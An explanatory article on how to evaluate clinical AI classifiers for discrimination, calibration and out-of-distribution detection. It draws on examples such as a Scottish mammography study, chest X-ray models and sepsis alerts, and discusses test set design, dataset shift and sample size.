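# Evaluating clinical AI classifiers for discrimination, calibration and out-of-distribution detection

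## What is measured, and why one measure is not enough

A clinical classifier is a computer model that uses patient data, such as an X-ray, an electrocardiogram or blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a particular disease. Hospitals use classifiers to choose whom to recall after screening, move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and warn a ward that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. An evaluation examines three things. Discrimination is how well the model gives higher probabilities to patients with the disease than to those without it. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequency of the disease. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means scoring how much each input differs from the training data and flagging inputs whose score exceeds a limit.

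### A screening model at a new site

A study of breast screening in north-east Scotland, published in 2023, shows how much a classifier's performance can differ across these properties. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, on the images of 55,916 women who had attended routine screening between April 2016 and March 2019. Human readers had already decided every case, so Mia's output did not affect any patient.

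Mia gives each woman a score from 0 to 1. Its maker had set the decision threshold beforehand, so that any woman scoring 0.1117 or above would be recalled for further tests. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 21,929 of the 45,444 women in the final test group, or 48.3%. The screening service had recalled about 5%. After the maker set new thresholds using a batch of local cases, the share Mia would have recalled fell to 13.0%.

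Part of the explanation is that nobody had evaluated Mia on this model of mammography machine before. The rest is an upgrade to the machines' software, which came to light by accident. With a first local threshold of 0.2938, the recall rate jumped at four of the machines, each on a different date, and the image headers showed that their software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8. Monthly recall was 8.3% to 13.2% under the old version and 23.8% to 38.6% under the new one. Mia had not changed, and the human readers did no worse after the upgrade. The 13.0% was therefore obtained with two thresholds, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it.

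Mia ranked women well throughout. Its disease AUROC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher value than a random patient without it, was 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A hospital that looked only at this number would not have known that the preset threshold would recall nearly half the women. Mia would have flagged 298 of the 303 cancers in the test group at the old threshold and 277 at the new one, so the reset would have avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 more cancers. The researchers called the reset "threshold calibration", but it only changed the cut-off. Calibration here means that, for example, three in ten women with a value of 0.3 have cancer, and the researchers did not report whether this was true.

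### From an image to a decision

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays to recognise pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). Suppose a breathless patient's X-ray goes into one of these networks. The software shrinks and crops the image to 224 by 224 pixels and standardises its brightness. The network's last layer then outputs two numbers, one for each disease.

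Each number is a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. If the pneumothorax logit is −1.39, the odds are 1 to 4 and the probability is 20%. A logit of 0 means a probability of 50%. The network scores the two diseases separately, so a patient can have a high probability of both.

To act on the model's probability, the hospital needs a decision threshold, the probability at or above which it acts. This X-ray goes straight to a radiologist if the threshold is 10%, but waits its turn if it is 30%. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds. For a model that helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery for an ovarian tumour, they explain that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary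 advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. That limit holds only if about 10% of the tumours given a probability of 10% are in fact malignant.

### Three questions about the same patient

Suppose another patient, with healthy lungs, arrives in the same hour as the patient with the pneumothorax. Discrimination is the model's ability to give the patient with the pneumothorax the higher score, which helps clinicians decide who should be seen first. It depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although the probabilities would then be too low to recommend advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

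Calibration matters when clinicians use a predicted probability of disease to decide whether to act. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% probability of pneumothorax will have one. This can only be checked across a group, because a single patient either has a pneumothorax or does not.

OOD detection is used to decide whether the model should assess a given patient at all. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), explains that a standard network produces scores for every input, even one quite unlike its training data. A knee X-ray sent to the chest queue by mistake gets a pneumothorax probability like any other image. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes such irrelevant inputs as frequent in real diagnostic systems and recommends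 filtering them out first. It also suggests that this may be fairly easy when the image shows another part of the body, because hospitals take medical images under standard conditions. An image of the right kind from altered equipment, as in Scotland, differs more subtly from the training data.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to patient records. It describes a sepsis model that marks unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them.

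### Three ways a hospital can differ

OOD detection deals with one input at a time. A whole hospital can also differ from the one that supplied the training data, which evaluators call a shift. The definitions below follow the survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026).

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to disease stays the same. The Scottish software upgrade is close to a pure example. The recall rate at each machine jumped on the date that machine was upgraded, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely cause.

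A prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of university hospitals, which may treat more patients with a given disease than regional hospitals do. A model developed at a university hospital will tend to overestimate risk at a regional one. Each patient still resembles those the model was developed on, so a detector that checks one image at a time has no unusual image to flag.

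But prevalence seldom changes alone. The same paper describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed at centres where 31% of patients had the disease and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% did. Its predictions in Innsbruck were too high, although one would expect the difference in prevalence alone to make them too low.

Concept shift is a change in what the label means or in how inputs relate to disease. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert because, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around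 the arrival of the first COVID-19 cases. The rise is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left sicker patients on the wards, and the study did not measure whether the alerts were right. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives an example of a shift in labels, in which hospitals in one international project grade the same images by slightly different policies.

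Some failures fall into more than one of these categories. In *Translating AI to Clinical Practice*, Choi, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to tell progressive from stable lung fibrosis on CT scans. The hospital that supplied the training data normally scanned patients face down but often scanned severely ill patients on their backs, and the model learned to rely on position. It was right almost every time on held-back scans from that hospital. On an independent test set, it correctly identified 45.3% of the progressive cases and 54.7% of the stable ones, which is no better than chance. Both the inputs and the link between patient position and disease had changed.

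Identifying the type of shift correctly matters because the remedies differ. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note that a light adjustment of the outputs can often correct a prevalence shift, but may badly damage calibration if the cause is a covariate shift. The two are easy to confuse because a change in the images can move a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in disease frequency. After the Scottish upgrade, for example, someone monitoring only the recall rate would have seen what looked like a sudden rise in breast cancer.

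Not every change is a shift that matters. Finlayson and colleagues list the switch to high-sensitivity troponin tests, which are blood tests for heart damage, among their examples of dataset shift. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports on two hospitals that made this switch in 2015, and the monitoring found no shift in the data. Evaluators therefore have to declare in advance which differences count as out-of-distribution.

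### The argument for testing all three

Discrimination, calibration and out-of-distribution detection can each fail while the other two look sound, and each failure harms patients in a different way. A good result on one therefore cannot replace a test of another. One example of each failure is enough to show this, and the proofs come later.

A model can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) compare two models that predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, tested on two million British patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. This would lead to overtreatment. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206.

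A model can also be well calibrated but discriminate poorly. If 49% of the ovarian tumours in a group are malignant, a model that gives every woman a 49% probability of malignancy is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. With a threshold of 10%, every woman would get advanced surgery, whether her tumour is benign or malignant. Improving calibration does not fix poor discrimination. *SECURE-AI* (2026), a study of software that detects coughs in sound recordings, rescaled overconfident probabilities and chose a new threshold to match. High-confidence errors fell by 14.7 percentage points, but the F1 score, which reflects both missed coughs and false alarms, rose by only 1.9. The rescaling also did not show which recordings were far from the reference data.

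Failures of OOD detection are the hardest to notice, because an ordinary test set contains few unfamiliar inputs and averaging dilutes the errors on them. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* illustrates this with BoneXpert, software that estimates a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray. In a test on 200 images, if the error on one child grew from four months to two years, that child's result would be badly wrong, but the average error would rise by only 2.4%.

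### When ranking might be enough

A reasonable objection is that many models never make a decision, and that good discrimination at external validation should be enough for them. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from another place, period or setting. For example, if a radiologist reads every X-ray the same day, the model only sets the reading order, and discrimination measures how well it orders the cases.

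Calibration mostly doesn't matter when a model is used only to order a queue. If the model doubles everyone's predicted odds of disease, the order doesn't change. But calibration does matter when one queue mixes images from different sources. After the Scottish upgrade, Mia needed a threshold of 0.4319 instead of 0.2712. If women scanned on upgraded and older machines had shared a worklist, those scanned on upgraded machines would have tended to move up it for reasons unrelated to cancer. Calculating AUROC separately for each machine would not have revealed the problem.

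Departments also tend to add decision thresholds to their worklists, such as marking every image above some probability as urgent or leaving those below another until Monday. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* makes the general point that miscalibrated predictions may not affect the AUROC but still cause problems when someone applies a threshold.

Even setting calibration aside, a model that sorts a worklist needs some protection against unfamiliar inputs, because it also ranks the images it misjudges. At the second hospital in the study by Zhang and colleagues, one network's wrong pneumothorax predictions had an average confidence of 0.83. Some confident errors are unavoidable, since a perfectly calibrated model that gives each of 100 patients a 5% probability of disease will miss about five cases. But a confident error gives the reader no reason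 to look again, and a pneumothorax with a low score waits at the bottom of the worklist.

What an evaluation must establish therefore depends on the use.

| Use of the model | Discrimination | Calibration | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering a list that clinicians read in full | Determines the benefit | Can be left out if the images come from one site and one type of machine | Needed, so that unfamiliar images reach a person early |
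| Recalling, referring or treating above a threshold | Needed | Needed, above all near the threshold | Needed |
| Telling a patient the risk | Moderate may do | Indispensable | Needed |
| Acting without a clinician's check | Needed | Needed wherever a probability triggers the action | Indispensable |

The third row reflects the situation of couples considering IVF. A model that strongly overestimates the chance of a birth gives them false hope and is clinically unacceptable, however well it separates treatments that will succeed from those that will not. The last row reflects the example of BoneXpert, which can work unsupervised because it rejects images outside its own limits. Its developers argue that supervised use needs the same safeguard, and in their test the software rejected few images (at most 0.4%).

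## Choosing the data to test on

An evaluation needs patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, patients from at least one other site, and a set of inputs that the model may handle badly or was never meant to handle. The hard parts are deciding what belongs in that last set and making sure that labels mean the same thing at every site.

### Patients from the source and from elsewhere

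Testing a model on held-out patients from the same source as its training data shows whether it learned anything beyond the peculiarities of its training examples. Scores on the training patients can be far too high. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, fitted models that predict death after injury to samples from a trial of 20,207 patients. With small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to the whole trial scored 0.815.

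A random split of one dataset removes this inflation but does little else. Collins and colleagues object to calling the second part "independent" because both parts come from the same source. They also advise against splitting a small dataset, because it leaves both parts too small. They prefer methods such as cross-validation, in which researchers train the model several times, each time testing it on a different group left out of training.

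Only external validation shows how a model performs outside the setting where it was developed. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, distinguish reproducibility (performance in a population similar to the original one) from transportability (performance in a deliberately different one, such as hospital patients for a model built in general practice). In both cases, the test patients must resemble those the model will serve. UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so testing on it doesn't show how a model performs for younger or older people. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, make a similar point about MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital in which critically ill patients are over-represented.

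The external test set should also keep the natural proportions of patients with each disease. Rafferty and Rajan compared models across four public X-ray collections after reducing the over-represented categories in each. This is reasonable for comparing how models rank patients, but it changes how common each disease is, so the reduced sets can't be used to check calibration for the hospitals they came from.

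### Freezing the system and separating the patients

The test covers every step from image file to clinical action. Before seeing any results, evaluators therefore have to finalize the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the image preprocessing, the decision threshold, the OOD limit and any recalibration map (a formula that corrects the model's raw probabilities). If they adjust any of these after looking at the test results, they are using the test patients' data as training data.

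Rafferty and Rajan chose their thresholds on validation patients from the source and applied them unchanged to the other collections. *CAMEO* (2026), a project on skin images, shows how to set an OOD limit the same way. The researchers scored each source validation image for similarity to the training data and set the limit at the 5th percentile, 0.9426, so that 95% of those images pass. A new hospital would need to measure whether 95% of its own suitable images also pass.

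A hospital that intends to recalibrate the model before using it should do so on a separate batch of local patients, as the Scottish researchers did for their thresholds, and report results from before and after recalibration.

No patient should appear in both the training and test sets. Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, used 10,661 images of single blood cells from only 73 people, some with leukaemia. If one person's cells are in both sets, a model can recognise that person's staining instead of the disease. Splitting the images at random, rather than by person, raised the AUROC by about 0.04. Albzour measured this with simple classifiers with little capacity to memorise individuals, so the increase could be larger for a fully trained network.

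Public collections can also overlap. *CLASP* (2026) tests OOD detection with two large sets of chest X-rays, and its benchmark excludes images in one set that duplicate images in the other.

### Near and far

Researchers grade OOD inputs by how much they differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data. An example is the same kind of scan showing a disease that was absent from training. Far-OOD inputs, such as scans of another organ, differ in both content and appearance.

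*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) provides three graded benchmarks built from 14 medical datasets. One starts from a model that distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on T1-weighted MRI, a common type of brain MRI. The mildest changes, which the researchers call "covariate-shifted in-distribution", are scans from a scanner withheld from training and scans of another MRI type. The near-OOD sets contain brains with stroke lesions, brains with large tumours, and CT scans of the same people. The far-OOD sets are MRI scans of the heart and abdomen.

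The CT scans show that the grading takes judgement. The people and their diagnoses are the same, so by a strict definition this would be a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues counted it as near-OOD because brain shrinkage is harder to see on CT, and one can reasonably expect the classifier to become unreliable.

Far-OOD tests check whether a detector rejects misdirected images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that software for retinal images can be sent chest X-rays and photographs of the outside of the eye. But a detector that rejects these may still fail to flag an image that shows a stroke.

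Near-OOD tests can mislead when the in-distribution and OOD scans come from different sources. The brain benchmark in *CLASP* compares healthy scans from one collection with tumour scans from another, so a detector could separate them by the tumours or by unrelated differences in scanners and processing. Such differences are easy to learn. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell which collection a chest X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift even when they were meant to find new content. Adding ordinary scans from the same outside source to the test can expose this problem. If the detector flags healthy brains from the tumour collection as often as it flags the tumours, it is responding to the collection rather than to the tumours.

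Tuning a detector on its test inputs also makes it look better than it is. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detection methods, partly on skin photographs with ink marks or colour charts in them. For each type of mark, it reported the settings that had worked best on that type. This is fair for comparing the methods at their best, but a hospital cannot choose settings this way because it does not know what kind of image will arrive next. Gutbrod and colleagues split every OOD dataset into tuning and testing parts, which is stricter, although both parts still contain the same kind of unfamiliar image.

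### Should a detector accept images from a new scanner?

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes the mainstream view in computer vision that a model should cope with covariate shift and a detector should flag only semantic shift, meaning new content. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that treating covariate-shifted images as OOD contradicts the aim of machine learning, which is to generalise beyond the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which a model should still recognise as a dog. The benchmark's full-spectrum test groups such images with ordinary ones, so flagging them counts as an error.

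This view also makes practical sense in a hospital. If the classifier correctly classifies the new scanner's images, radiologists would have to review them unnecessarily if a detector flagged them all.

The same detector result can be good or bad depending on which images count as OOD. Suppose a detector flags 180 of 200 images from a new scanner. That is a 90% detection rate if those images count as OOD, but 180 false alarms if they count as in-distribution.

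Gutbrod and colleagues want researchers to test separately whether the classifier still works on the shifted images and whether the detector can tell them from the source images. Because medical training data are scarce and privacy rules restrict access to them, it may not be possible to train a model that works on every scanner. Detecting the shift may then help more than trying to make the model robust to it. *CURE-OOD* (2026) also argues for detection in models that predict survival, so that clinicians learn of a doubtful prediction before it affects a patient. Separate testing gives more information than pooling, but it only measures which shifts a detector can identify, not whether a hospital should want an alarm for them.

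A third position is to accept the shifted images that the classifier gets right and flag the ones it gets wrong, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls failure detection. Anthony and colleagues object that a correct answer can be luck. If ink covers the part of a mole that matters, nobody should trust the prediction, even if it is right.

They argue that covariate shifts run "from benign corruptions to task-invalidating artefacts", so researchers have to specify which ones a detector should catch. In their test, a skin-lesion classifier trained on clean images lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink. Some of that loss may come from the lesions themselves, since doctors do not mark skin at random. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend a rule that accepts every covariate shift, and the harmless scanner makes it just as hard to defend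 one that flags them all.

### Deciding by intended use

Before the final test, evaluators should decide which kinds of change the hospital would want the detector to flag. It should flag any input outside the intended use, and any image that no longer shows what a clinician would need to see, even if the model would have been right. For each other kind of change, evaluators can run the frozen model on a pilot sample of such images and check its performance against limits they set beforehand. The detector should accept these images if the model meets the limits, and otherwise flag them until someone repairs the model. Deciding by kind of image, rather than by whether the model got each image right, avoids rewarding lucky predictions. The pilot patients must stay out of the final test.

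For a model that looks for pneumothorax on adults' chest X-rays, the rule works out like this:

| Input | What the detector should do |
|---|---|
| New scanner, pilot results within the limits | Accept; a flag is a false alarm |
| New scanner, pilot results outside the limits | Flag until the model is repaired |
| X-ray too dark to show the edge of the lung | Flag, and repeat the X-ray |
| Adult with a lung disease absent from the training data | Accept if the pilot results are within the limits |
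| Child's chest X-ray, or a knee | Flag |

The detector should accept a patient with an unseen disease if the model's question still has a right answer. For example, a model that checks for pneumothorax can still be right about a patient with any other lung disease. If the model must choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, the detector should flag a disease that is not on the list, because every answer available to the model would be wrong.

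The answer also depends on what the hospital does with the output. After the Scottish software upgrade, a hospital could have accepted images from the upgraded machines in a worklist containing only those images, but not in a recall tool with a fixed threshold. Retaking the images would have been pointless, because human readers did no worse with them. An alarm for each machine, prompting staff to set a new threshold, would have been more useful than an alarm for each woman.

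*PROTON* (2026), which tests a detector on retinal photographs, proposes retaking the image after a covariate shift, and sending images with new content to a specialist or rejecting them. The detector automatically sorted shifts into three types with an F1 score of 0.70, where 1 is perfect, so a person would still need to check the type assigned to a flagged image.

### When hospitals label differently

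A model can appear to fail at a second hospital because the two hospitals define the disease differently. Most large chest X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads the radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that the software labelled as pneumonia even though the radiologist had found nothing to suggest it. A model that correctly found no pneumonia on that X-ray would be marked wrong.

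The way a collection labels uncertain findings also affects how often a model appears to be right. CheXpert gives them a separate label, while ChestX-ray14 often labels them as positive or negative. Suppose a model flags 100 X-rays for pleural effusion, and in their reports the radiologists confirmed fluid in 70, could not exclude it in 20 and ruled it out in 10. The model was right 90 times if a hospital counts uncertain findings as positive, but only 70 times if it counts them as negative.

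Categories may not match between datasets either. To compare the four collections, Rafferty and Rajan counted "lung lesion" as lung cancer in two of them, and "mass" or "nodule" as lung cancer in the others. They did this on a radiologist's advice and left out vague labels such as "infiltration". But some nodules are benign, and the proportion that are benign may differ between hospitals, so a drop in performance on "lung cancer" could come partly from the labels.

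Evaluators can check for this by having the same clinicians relabel a random sample from both hospitals, using one written definition and without seeing the model's output. If the performance gap shrinks on the relabelled images, the labels were part of the cause. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists whether they agreed with existing labels from two of the collections, and the radiologists often disagreed. Seeing a label may bias clinicians towards it, so having them label the images without seeing the existing labels is a stricter check.

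### How many patients

Older rules of thumb set a minimum of 100 patients with the disease and 100 without for estimating the AUROC and the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The minimum is 200 of each for a calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted frequency.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* why small samples mislead. In their simulation, a perfectly calibrated model predicted whether COVID-19 patients would deteriorate in hospital, for 100 groups of 100 patients. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the groups' calibration curves gave observed frequencies from 0 to about 30%. An evaluator with only one of these groups could easily have rejected the model despite its perfect calibration.

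They then calculated that a real test of the model would need 347 patients for the AUROC, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected cases, and 949 for the calibration slope. The test should use the largest of these samples, in which about 408 patients would deteriorate. With 949 patients, the simulated curves mostly spread over 5 to 15 percentage points, whereas they spread over 15 to 20 with the 466 patients that the 200-case rule implies.

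These totals assume that 43% of patients deteriorate, and rarer diseases need far more patients. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give the formula for the ratio of observed to expected cases:

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the share of patients with the disease and SE is the acceptable standard error for the logarithm of the ratio. With φ at 0.43 and SE at 0.056, N is 423. If only 1% have the disease, the same precision takes about 31,600 patients, 316 of them with the disease. A looser standard may be enough then, because a 10% relative error in a 1% risk is only 0.1 percentage points. To estimate the calibration slope of a model that predicts fainting, *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* calculated a sample size of about 8,000 people,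 including at least 400 who faint.

If a model has a fixed threshold, the test set also needs enough patients with the disease to estimate sensitivity, the share of them that the model catches. With the formula from Whittle and colleagues, an expected sensitivity of 90% and a 95% confidence interval 10 points wide require about 138 patients with the disease. If 5% of patients have it, that means testing about 2,770 patients. The same calculation works for OOD sets, so testing a detector that is expected to catch 90% of one kind of OOD input takes about 138 examples of that kind. The free program pmvalsampsize does these calculations for disease classifiers.

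The number of patients is the relevant measure of a test set's size, because images of the same person resemble each other. Albzour's external test set has 1,867 images from only 28 people. A large dataset can also have few cases of a particular disease. Rafferty and Rajan's prepared version of the Spanish collection PadChest had 20,817 images, of which 48 showed a pneumothorax. They set aside a tenth of the patients for testing, which would leave about five pneumothorax images in the test set.

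### A detection test that was too easy

*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (Gupta and Monga, 2026) describes a network that classifies brain MRI images as one of three tumour types or no tumour, with a two-stage filter to reject invalid inputs. Gupta and Monga tested the filter on 50 MRI images and 50 photographs, X-rays and non-medical images, and report 99% accuracy.

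The first stage only checks whether an image is in colour, by comparing its red, green and blue values. This check alone was 97% accurate, which shows that the test was easy. It would let through a brain CT, an ultrasound scan or an MRI spoiled by movement. The second stage would have to catch those, but the test did not include any.

The published error rates are also imprecise and inconsistent. With 50 images of each kind, an observed error rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The reported false-positive rate is 6% for the first stage and 2% for the whole filter. If false positives are MRI images wrongly rejected, the second stage cannot lower the rate, because images rejected at the first stage never reach it. If they are foreign images wrongly accepted, the second stage can lower the rate, but the whole filter cannot then accept the reported 100% of MRI images,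 because the second stage accepts only 98%.

The dataset has no patient identifiers, so nobody can check whether images of the same patient were in both the training and test sets. The classifier's test accuracy of 96.7% may therefore also be too high. Gupta and Monga acknowledge this and call the detection benchmark preliminary. They plan to add other types of scan and damaged MRI images, and to test the classifier on patients from outside the dataset.

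## Measuring discrimination

To measure discrimination, an evaluator needs each test patient's predicted probability and true diagnosis. The standard measure is the disease AUROC. Across all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, it is the share in which the sick patient has the higher predicted probability.

### Counting pairs

Suppose six people have a chest X-ray, and three of them have a pneumothorax. The model gives the sick patients probabilities of 70%, 40% and 15%, and the healthy ones 50%, 10% and 5%. Pairing each sick patient with each healthy one gives nine pairs. The sick patient at 70% ranks above all three healthy patients. The other two sick patients each rank above the healthy patients at 10% and 5%, but below the one at 50%. The sick patient ranks higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

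AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of sick patients who score at or above a threshold against the share of healthy patients who do, for every possible threshold. As the threshold falls past the six patients, the curve moves up by a third for each sick patient and right by a third for each healthy one. The steps, in order, are up, right, up, up, right, right. The area under the curve is also 7/9.

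The AUROC depends only on the order in which the model ranks the patients. Dividing all six probabilities by 100, as in the ovarian example, leaves the same seven pairs in the right order. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the AUROC either. Correcting a model's probabilities with a single order-preserving formula therefore can't improve its AUROC. But if a hospital uses one formula for its old scanner and another for its new one, patients from the two scanners can swap places, and the AUROC for the whole group can rise or fall. Rounding can also change the AUROC by creating ties.

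### Results at the decision threshold

The AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a hospital usually uses only one. Four measures describe performance at that threshold. In a constructed example from *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), the model flags 68 of 100 sick patients and 4 of 100 healthy ones.

- Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags: 68 of 100, or 68%.
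- Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged: 96 of 100, or 96%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are sick: 68 of 72, or 94.4%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy: 96 of 128, or 75%.

Van Calster and colleagues consider predictive values more relevant to clinicians than sensitivity and specificity, which are conditional on a true diagnosis that nobody knows when the model makes its prediction.

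Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. In the second half of the example, the same model meets 100 sick and 1,900 healthy patients. It still flags 68% of the sick and 4% of the healthy, but 4% of the healthy is now 76 people, so fewer than half of the flagged patients are sick. The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

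| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 96% | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| 5% | 68% | 96% | 47.2% | 98.3% |
| 1% | 68% | 96% | 14.7% | 99.7% |

The AUROC is 0.934 at both 50% and 5% prevalence, because adding more healthy patients of the same kind doesn't change the share of pairs in the right order. But if a hospital's healthy patients have more scars and old fractures, the AUROC and specificity may both be different there.

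Evaluators should report all four measures at the threshold they fixed before external testing. Rafferty and Rajan, for example, trained ResNet50, a common image network, on CheXpert and set its thresholds there. On CheXpert's own test images, it averaged 84% sensitivity and 79% specificity. With the same thresholds on MIMIC-CXR, sensitivity rose to 90% but specificity fell to 32%. Choosing new thresholds using the MIMIC-CXR labels would have hidden how many false alarms the original ones cause.

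Some researchers choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because the index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, and the two are almost never equally important in medicine.

### The dispute over rare diseases

A classifier can have a high AUROC but a very low PPV when the disease is rare. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on a competition to find early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The winning entry had an AUROC of 0.920. At the threshold where it caught 90% of the abnormal images, its PPV was 32% on the full test set, in which 12% of images were abnormal. When the organisers resampled the images to include 100 normal ones for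 each abnormal one, the PPV was 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for each correct one. Both results imply that the model flagged roughly a quarter of the normal images, so the PPV fell because abnormal images were rarer, not because the model had got worse.

Results like this lead many researchers to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots PPV against sensitivity, which computer scientists call precision and recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that people misread specificity when healthy cases far outnumber sick ones, and that precision shows directly what fraction of flagged cases are real. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, ranked entries in a chest X-ray competition by average precision, a common way of calculating the AUPRC. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which predicts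 dementia, also uses the AUPRC as its main measure of discrimination.

Average precision is the average of the PPVs at each sick patient as you go down the list from the highest probability. For the six patients above, these values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. If there were ten healthy patients at each of the three healthy probabilities instead of one, the values would be 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the average would fall to 0.47. The AUROC would still be 0.78, with 70 of 90 pairs in the right order.

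Van Calster and colleagues object mainly that the AUPRC mixes discrimination with prevalence, so a low value may only mean that the disease is rare. It also takes no direct account of true negatives, the healthy patients correctly classified as negative. That may be fine for a search engine, whose users rarely care how many irrelevant pages it left out, but in medicine those patients are spared a biopsy or an operation.

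In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested the claim that AUROC exaggerates performance on rare conditions. They simulated three classifiers of different quality, with 1, 9 or 99 healthy cases for each sick one. Each classifier's typical AUROC stayed the same at all three ratios, while its AUPRC changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence from the AUPRC, or dividing the AUPRC by the prevalence, did not remove its dependence on the ratio. The ROC curve does not conceal the PPV, which readers can calculate from the curve and the prevalence.

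But the AUROC has a weakness too, because easy healthy cases raise it. If 30 obviously healthy people, all with predicted probabilities below 5%, are added to the original six patients, the model ranks 97 of 99 pairs correctly and the AUROC rises from 0.78 to 0.98. Average precision stays at 0.81, because the new people are all at the bottom of the list. The higher AUROC is correct for the new group, which is easier to sort, but it is a poor measure of how well the model ranks patients who are hard to diagnose. The AUROC from a test set with many easy healthy cases will therefore overstate how well the model discriminates in a clinic that sees few of them.

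*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two measures also weight mistakes differently. If four patients, ranked from highest to lowest score, are healthy, sick, healthy and sick, the AUROC is 0.25 and the average precision, which estimates the AUPRC, is 0.50. Swapping the top two raises the AUROC to 0.50 and the average precision to 0.75. Swapping the bottom two instead also raises the AUROC to 0.50, but raises the average precision only to 0.58. The AUPRC thus gives more weight to improvements near the top of the list. This suits a programme that can follow up only a few patients, but not cancer screening, where the worst mistakes are cancers with low scores.

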